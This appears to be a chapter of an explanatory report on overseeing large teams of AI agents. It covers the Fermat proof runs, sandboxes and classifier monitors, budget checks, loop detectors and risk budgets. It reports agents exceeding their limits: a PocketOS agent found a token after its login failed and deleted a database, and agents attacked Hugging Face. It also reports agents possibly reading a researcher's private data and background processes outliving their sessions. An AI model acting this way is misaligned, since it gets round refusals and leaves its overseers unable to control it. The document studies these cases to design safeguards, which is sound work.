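Davenport doesn't cite a measurement for the figure of ten, but it would be about right if each agent acted once a minute and a person needed five seconds to check each action. That person could check twelve actions a minute, and so could supervise twelve agents. If each agent acts every two seconds, one person can't keep up with even a single agent, and checking every action of ten agents would take 25 reviewers working without a break.

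People can supervise many more agents if they check the finished work instead. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. The agents worked without active human intervention over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000. Their 100,000-line compiler could build the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, for three kinds of processor. Building the kernel is a demanding test of a compiler, and people can check the result without having followed the sessions.

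A larger example is Anthropic's computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians had known a proof since 1995. Claude agents translated the argument into Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that the agents finished in 11 days, largely without human help, and proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

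Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* is a timeline of a run by AI agents. They produced one theorem every 32 seconds on average, day and night, too fast for a person to review them as they appeared. The timeline states that people occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement but wrote no mathematics. Agents usually checked each other's statements before anyone tried to prove them, and caught several false ones early. On the third day, one agent pointed out an error in another's reasoning, and the second agent dropped its planned approach.

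In November 2026 Anthropic repeated the proof with 1,000 agents and no researcher directing them. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that the run took 28.7 hours. The team had one lead agent and 999 helpers, which used a shared database to claim tasks and exchange notes. They wrote about 2 billion tokens of output. A person reading five tokens a second without stopping would need almost 13 years to read it all.

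The second run was easier in some ways. The agents started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 results already proved in the first run. Anthropic also chose a task that suits a large team, and Martin calls the run a "toy experiment". In earlier tests with 100 agents on one shared machine, more than half of the runs had to be stopped or restarted because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. The 1,000 agents each had a separate virtual machine.

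Davenport is clearly right that nobody could follow what these agents were doing. The Fermat runs still succeeded because nobody had to follow them. Lean rejects a false proof no matter how many agents accept it, and a failed attempt uses up only computing time. In the damage formula, the harm per action was close to zero, so running many agents at high speed added little risk as long as they could act only on the proof.

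Keeping the agents working on the proof also required supervision, but software did most of it. Each agent in the November run worked in a sandbox without internet access. A classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable, checked every command and file edit before it ran, and another monitor reviewed the actions later. Software can check actions as fast as the agents take them, but it will miss some harmful ones. If each of the 1,000 agents took one action a minute, the team would take 1.7 million actions in 28.7 hours. If one in 10,000 were harmful and the classifier caught 99% of those, about two would get through. The sandbox would then have to contain them, and Martin accepts that no single layer of defence is enough.

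These successes all come from one company, which sells the models and chose which projects to publicise. *1 000 agents IA et 30 heures pour vérifier un théorème* (Imperatrice, 2026) describes the November run as a show of strength in a race with competitors. Mathematics and compilers also have unusually good automatic checks. Most office work, such as deciding which of an executive's emails to delete, has nothing comparable.

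Ethan Mollick, who teaches management, had expected that people would need to design teams of agents as carefully as they design companies, but in *The Dot and the Swarm* (2026) he writes that he was wrong and that AI can learn to organise work too. This answers a different question from Davenport's, because a well-organised group can still do something its owner doesn't want. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were organised well enough to divide up the work.

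Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when one uses another like a tool, with a defined request and reply, but struggle when they have to treat each other as long-lived peers. It also warns that existing institutions assume human-speed oversight is enough. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach (2026) argues that building well-behaved models one at a time isn't enough and that safety will depend on the environment agents share. Both are reasons to build controls into the systems agents use rather than ask people to watch more closely.

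Good results also don't show how the agents got them. Davenport mentions a run in which about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that the agents had accessed the data of a researcher who was close to solving it without AI. A proof checker can confirm that the solution is correct, but not whether the agents used someone's private work. Investigators need complete, searchable records of what the agents read to determine that.

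A legal limit on the number of agents would be a blunt remedy. Ten agents that each act ten times a second can do as much as a hundred that act once a second, and a company could get around a limit of ten by running many separate groups of nine. That limit would also have ruled out every project described here, including ones whose agents could hardly have harmed anyone.

Wang's alternative is to restrict how many agents have the authority to act. This would allow the Fermat runs and still reduce the risk from mistakes like the one at PocketOS. But it only works if the restrictions hold, and OpenAI's failed in July 2026. A strict cap on the number of agents would have kept that month's attack small even after the isolation failed. The cap would have had to include agents that were supposed to be working separately, because OpenAI never intended to run a swarm.

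## Limits that stop a whole run

A spending alert arrives after the money is spent, and the loop continues until somebody responds. A check before each call works without anyone's attention, because the scaffold blocks any call that would exceed the limit.

In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected 63 confirmed reports of agents overspending, from 21 open-source projects. The full catalogue has 110 entries, including requests for missing budget features. Retry loops are the largest group, with 27 entries. The largest loss a user reported was about $2,150. Khan looked for projects with such problems, so the catalogue shows that overspending recurs but not how common it is. Khan also found that the usual remedies act late, because they add up the cost of a call after the agent has made it.

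### Checking the budget before each call

A dependable check sets money aside before the call and corrects the amount afterwards:

```
1  estimate = the most that the next call could cost
2  lock the budget
3  if spent + reserved + estimate > limit: unlock it and stop the run
4  reserved = reserved + estimate
5  unlock the budget and make the call
6  lock the budget, replace the estimate with the actual cost, unlock it
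```

The lock lets only one agent at a time read and change the budget, which matters when agents work in parallel. Suppose 20 agents share a $10 limit and have spent $9.50, and each is about to make a $0.40 call. If each agent only compares the cost of its call with the money left, all 20 calls pass and the total reaches $17.50. If each agent has to reserve the cost first, one call passes, the other 19 fail, and the total stops at $9.90. When Khan tested this situation, agents overspent in all 30 trials without a lock and never overspent with a properly locked counter.

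A call can also fail in a way that leaves its cost unclear, for example when the connection drops. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, releases the reservation only if the call definitely never started. Otherwise, it charges the full estimate unless it has a better measurement.

Estimating a call's cost in advance is the hard part. The scaffold can count the input tokens and cap the output, but a safe estimate is usually too high. Khan's default method reserved four to six times the actual cost, so a run could stop with enough money left for several more calls. For reasoning models, the estimate can be too low because providers charge for hidden reasoning that the output cap may not cover.

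### Detecting repeated calls

A loop detector can act much sooner than a budget, which stops a loop only when the money runs out. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes one in OpenDev, a coding agent. The scaffold turns each tool call's name and arguments into a short fingerprint and keeps the last 20. If one fingerprint appears three times, the scaffold skips the call and warns the model to try something else. Because a model can ignore the warning, the scaffold pauses the run if the model makes the same call again and asks the user whether to allow it.

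Agents make the same call three times in a row often enough to make a limit on repeats worthwhile. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that one model made an identical call on at least three consecutive turns in 12.4% of its runs, and another did so in 28.9%.

The detector misses loops in which the calls differ, such as the WebShop agent's repeated rewording of its search. It also misses a repeating cycle of ten different calls, because each call appears only twice among the last 20. It can also interrupt an agent that has good reason to keep checking on a download. Requiring the results to match too, as *DeLoop* does, would let the agent continue if the download had advanced, but the detector would then miss a useless loop if each result contained the current time.

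### Testing for progress

A scaffold can instead check what the calls achieve. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends stopping and escalating the problem when recent passes have made no measurable change, for instance when the last three outputs are identical or the same error keeps returning. The guide describes this as the most important safeguard after a hard cap on the number of passes.

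Such a test can catch an agent that tries many different commands and gets the same error each time. It would not have caught BabyAGI, because each pass produced a new plan or article. To catch that kind of loop, the scaffold has to measure progress on the task, such as the number of articles finished or tests passed.

The measure also has to come from outside the model. *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* (Willison, 2026) describes a feature that keeps Codex looping until it evaluates the goal as complete or uses up a token budget. The feature seems to work mainly through prompts that Codex adds at the end of a turn. If the model incorrectly assessed its work as progress, the loop could continue until the budget ran out.

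### Time limits and circuit breakers

A time limit ends a loop even if every call is new and appears useful, but it doesn't control how much the agent does in that time. A one-hour limit would not have stopped the accounting agent, which made its 15,000 calls in less than an hour.

The effect of a time limit also depends on how it counts time. Docker's *Budget*, a page of documentation for its agent software, describes a limit on working time, the total length of all turns. This prevents a session from expiring while the user is away, but ten agents working in parallel would use up a ten-minute limit in about one minute. The software checks the limit only between turns, so a tool call that never returned would need its own time limit.

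A circuit breaker reacts to failures. After five failures in a row, for example, it might block calls to a service for a minute and then let one through to test whether the service has recovered. This protects an overloaded service, but it may not end the loop, because one test call a minute still adds up to 1,440 calls a day.

Agents that use the same service should share a circuit breaker. If each breaker trips after five failures, 100 agents with separate breakers could send 500 failing requests before all of them stopped. A shared breaker would stop them all after five failures, though requests already in progress could also fail. These breakers don't react to harmful calls that succeed, such as the deletions in Summer Yue's inbox.

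### Spending caps set by the provider

A provider can enforce a spending cap on its own servers, where a faulty scaffold can't bypass it. Google Cloud lets customers choose an amount at which it pauses a service, and warns them at 50%, 80% and 100% of that amount. Usage reports lag, so the pause comes late, and the customer pays for anything spent in the meantime. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* puts the delay at about ten minutes for the Gemini API, which developers use to call Google's models. At the accounting agent's rate, ten minutes would cost more than $8,300.

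Such a cap also pauses the service for harmless programs that share it, but doesn't stop an agent from spending money with another company. According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, the service resumes automatically at the start of the next budget period, typically the first of the month, so an agent still retrying then could start spending again.

### Cancelling every descendant

Stopping the first agent doesn't necessarily stop what it started. Ash's two background programs kept running after Ash finished, and so did the servers that the DN42 agent rented.

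To cancel a whole tree, a scaffold needs a record of every agent and program in the run. It should first block new ones from starting, or an agent could start a sub-agent just after the scaffold makes its list. It can then tell each agent to stop and forcibly close any that don't respond.

OpenDev checks for cancellation at six points in each pass through the loop. It also starts commands in process groups, which let the operating system close a command together with the programs it launched. Rented servers are outside these groups, so the scaffold would have to keep a separate list of them and ask the cloud provider to delete each one.

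### One budget for a whole tree

If every agent has its own budget, the total they can spend grows with the number of agents. At $0.50 each, the 3,906 agents in a tree with five layers and a fan-out of five could spend $1,953. Docker therefore makes agents that use the same named budget share one amount. Spending accumulates across all the user's messages in a session and resets when a new session starts.

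OpenAI added a shared token budget to Codex in June 2026. One of its developers, rka-oai (2026), in *[codex] rollout budget implementation (2/N)*, describes a single ledger for all the agents in a run. Codex records token use in the ledger whenever a response is complete, and periodically sends each agent the number of tokens remaining.

A second change stops agents when the tokens run out. As rka-oai (2026), in *[codex] abort turns when rollout budgets expire (token budget 3/3)*, explains, Codex ends the turn of the agent whose response exhausted the budget but doesn't interrupt the others. Each of them can finish its current response and stops when Codex records the tokens it used. The developer calls this a "soft boundary".

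Spending can therefore pass the limit by about one response per active agent. Vaughan, in *Rollout Token Budgets and Multi-Agent Delegation*, gives the example of ten agents whose responses average 2,000 tokens. With a limit of 500,000, the worst case is:

```
recorded when all ten calls are in progress    499,999
ten responses of 2,000 tokens each            + 20,000
final total                                    519,999
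```

The excess can be much larger, because Codex also counts new input toward the limit. If each of the ten agents had just read a 50,000-token file, their calls would add 520,000 tokens and more than double the total. This assumes that input and output tokens count equally, the default in OpenAI's sample configuration. Vaughan gives a default weight of one-tenth for input tokens, which would reduce the excess to 70,000.

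The ledger is also a poor measure of cost. It apparently leaves out cached tokens, since the tests for the change refer to "non-cached input". In the earlier example of a 100-call loop with caching, the ledger would record only 208,000 of the 10.9 million input tokens, and the omitted tokens would make up 84% of the input cost.

Codex checks the ledger after each response, so it can still make another call when the budget is empty. A program that started a new turn whenever one ended would get one more response each time. An automated reviewer also warned that the count restarted from zero when a user resumed a run.

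Another way to limit a tree of agents is to divide the money. A parent gives each sub-agent part of its own budget and keeps the rest, so the parts never add up to more than the original amount. No single sub-agent can use up everything, but one may run out while another has money left. Khan wrote a software library that stops a program from compiling if it copies a budget or spends one it has already given away. With one agent, a four-line counter enforced the limit just as well. The library's advantage is catching developers' mistakes when several agents share the money.

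### Four safeguards tested on recorded attacks

Zhang and colleagues combined four limits against denial-of-wallet attacks, in which a tool's results make an agent run up its owner's bill. The scaffold checks the limits before returning a tool's result to the model. The table gives the middle of three settings.

| What the scaffold measures | When it stops the run |
|---|---|
| Size of the input | Above 50,000 tokens per session or 20,000 per turn |
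| Growth since the last call | Above 10,000 tokens, or above 2,000 if that is also more than three times the first call's input |
| Tool calls | Above 3 per turn, 15 in total, or 5 consecutive turns with calls |
| Cost so far | Above $0.10 |

The researchers replayed 41 recorded attacks, and all three settings stopped every one. The growth check acted first in 40 of them. Recorded attacks can't adapt to a defence, so the researchers also built six sequences that stayed below the growth limit. The other three limits stopped these after at most about $0.105 of spending.

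In live tests, the safeguards stopped 23 of 25 attacks before the next model call, and the provider had already rejected the other two because they were too large. In a separate set-up, the agent completed all 20 harmless tasks, but those tasks had only four steps each, so they don't show that the limits would let longer tasks finish. Even the loosest setting allowed only 30 tool calls in total.

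Zhang and colleagues looked for such safeguards in the full code of 95 randomly chosen public projects that connect agents to tools. They found a working safeguard in 17 (17.9%). Only one project limited cost, and none had all four types.

The projects were mostly tool servers, so the 82% figure isn't the share of agents that run without limits. Zhang and colleagues argue that the scaffold should control what goes back to the model, and the maintainers of a widely used toolkit for tool servers said the same when Zhang's team reported the problem to them. Some of these servers may therefore work with scaffolds that have limits. The audit also couldn't count limits that operators set outside the code.

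### A budget for risk

A harmless search and the deletion of a database count equally against a token budget if they use the same number of tokens. Wang proposes a second budget, measured in probability of harm, which all the agents in a tree share. Agents can think and start sub-agents in a sandbox without using any of this budget. When an agent requests an irreversible action, a separate program estimates the risk. If the remaining budget covers the estimated risk, the program deducts it and permits the action once.

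If the owner accepts a 1% chance of harm over the whole run, and each installation of new code on a live service carries a risk of at most 0.2%, the risk budget covers five installations across all agents in the tree. Each retry also counts against the budget, so an agent stuck in a loop would have to stop after five attempts.

Wang proves that the chance of any harm in the run can't exceed the budget, as long as each charge is at least as large as the true risk of that action. The proof uses the fact that the chance of at least one of several events is never greater than the sum of their chances:

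```
chance of any harm  <=  expected total of the charges  <=  budget
```

This holds for any number of agents, even if their errors are related. If there is a 1% chance that all the agents share a defect that is certain to cause harm, the first action must be counted as at least a 1% risk, which uses up the whole budget.

Counting only actions against the budget also leaves more room to explore than counting every new agent. In Wang's simulation, the budget was 5% and each counted item used one percentage point. The system could compare only five candidate solutions when every candidate counted, but it compared 14 when only the chosen one did. The average result was 5.75% better with 14 candidates, although the simulation used invented quality scores and no real agents.

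Wang's approach requires valid risk estimates but doesn't provide a way to obtain them. If the true risk of each installation is 2% instead of 0.2%, five installations could have a combined 10% chance of causing harm. Supporting an estimate of 0.2% with 95% confidence through testing alone would take about 1,500 trials without a failure. The tests would also have to resemble the actions that agents request, which may be riskier than average if a parent grants authority mainly for difficult work.

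The risk budget doesn't limit the resources agents use inside the sandbox, so a loop there could continue indefinitely. Wang therefore keeps separate limits on computing and on the number of active agents.

### The costs of stopping a run

A limit can easily stop useful work. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the middle setting's limit on consecutive tool-calling turns interrupted all 60 workflows of 8 to 12 steps. In another test, a fixed limit of $0.10 cut off 9 of 24 tasks, each after the agent had completed nine of ten milestones.

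The researchers then tried releasing more money, up to $0.16 in total, after the scaffold verified certain milestones. The agent completed 22 of the 24 tasks, compared with 13 under the fixed limit. The average cost per session rose from $0.099 to $0.113, but the cost per completed task fell from about $0.18 to $0.12 because less money went on unfinished work. The test doesn't show whether checking the milestones helped, since raising the limit to $0.16 without checking them might have worked as well.

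Stopping can also leave work half done. If an agent is moving customer records one at a time, a limit may stop it after it deletes a record from the old database but before it adds that record to the new one. Checking limits between turns doesn't prevent this, because the two steps may be in different turns. The scaffold could always let the agent finish a move it has started, or reserve part of the budget for finishing or undoing that move.

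People who lose useful work to a limit may raise it or turn it off, and some products make this easy. Docker's message includes the exact setting to raise, and Google Cloud's email explains how to lift the cap. These instructions help the owner of a legitimate long run, but they also let someone restart a runaway without finding its cause. Docker at least requires the user to edit the configuration file rather than press a button to continue, which is easier to do out of habit. Users may also answer OpenDev's question about repeated calls out of habit.

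The agent may also treat a refusal as one more error to overcome. When a tool fails and the model stops making calls, OpenDev sends it advice on how to recover, up to three times. It does this for denied permissions as well as missing files. Another attempt makes sense if the agent mistyped a file name, but after a refusal, the same advice could lead it to look for a way around the restriction. After its own login failed, the PocketOS agent found the token that it used to delete the database.

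Codex's developers met a milder form of this problem while building the shared budget. A reviewer asked whether Codex would report a general error if the budget ran out while it was summarising a long history. The developer, rka-oai, confirmed that it would and at first thought this was acceptable because the purpose was to end the run, but later changed the code so that Codex ends the turn without reporting an error or retrying.
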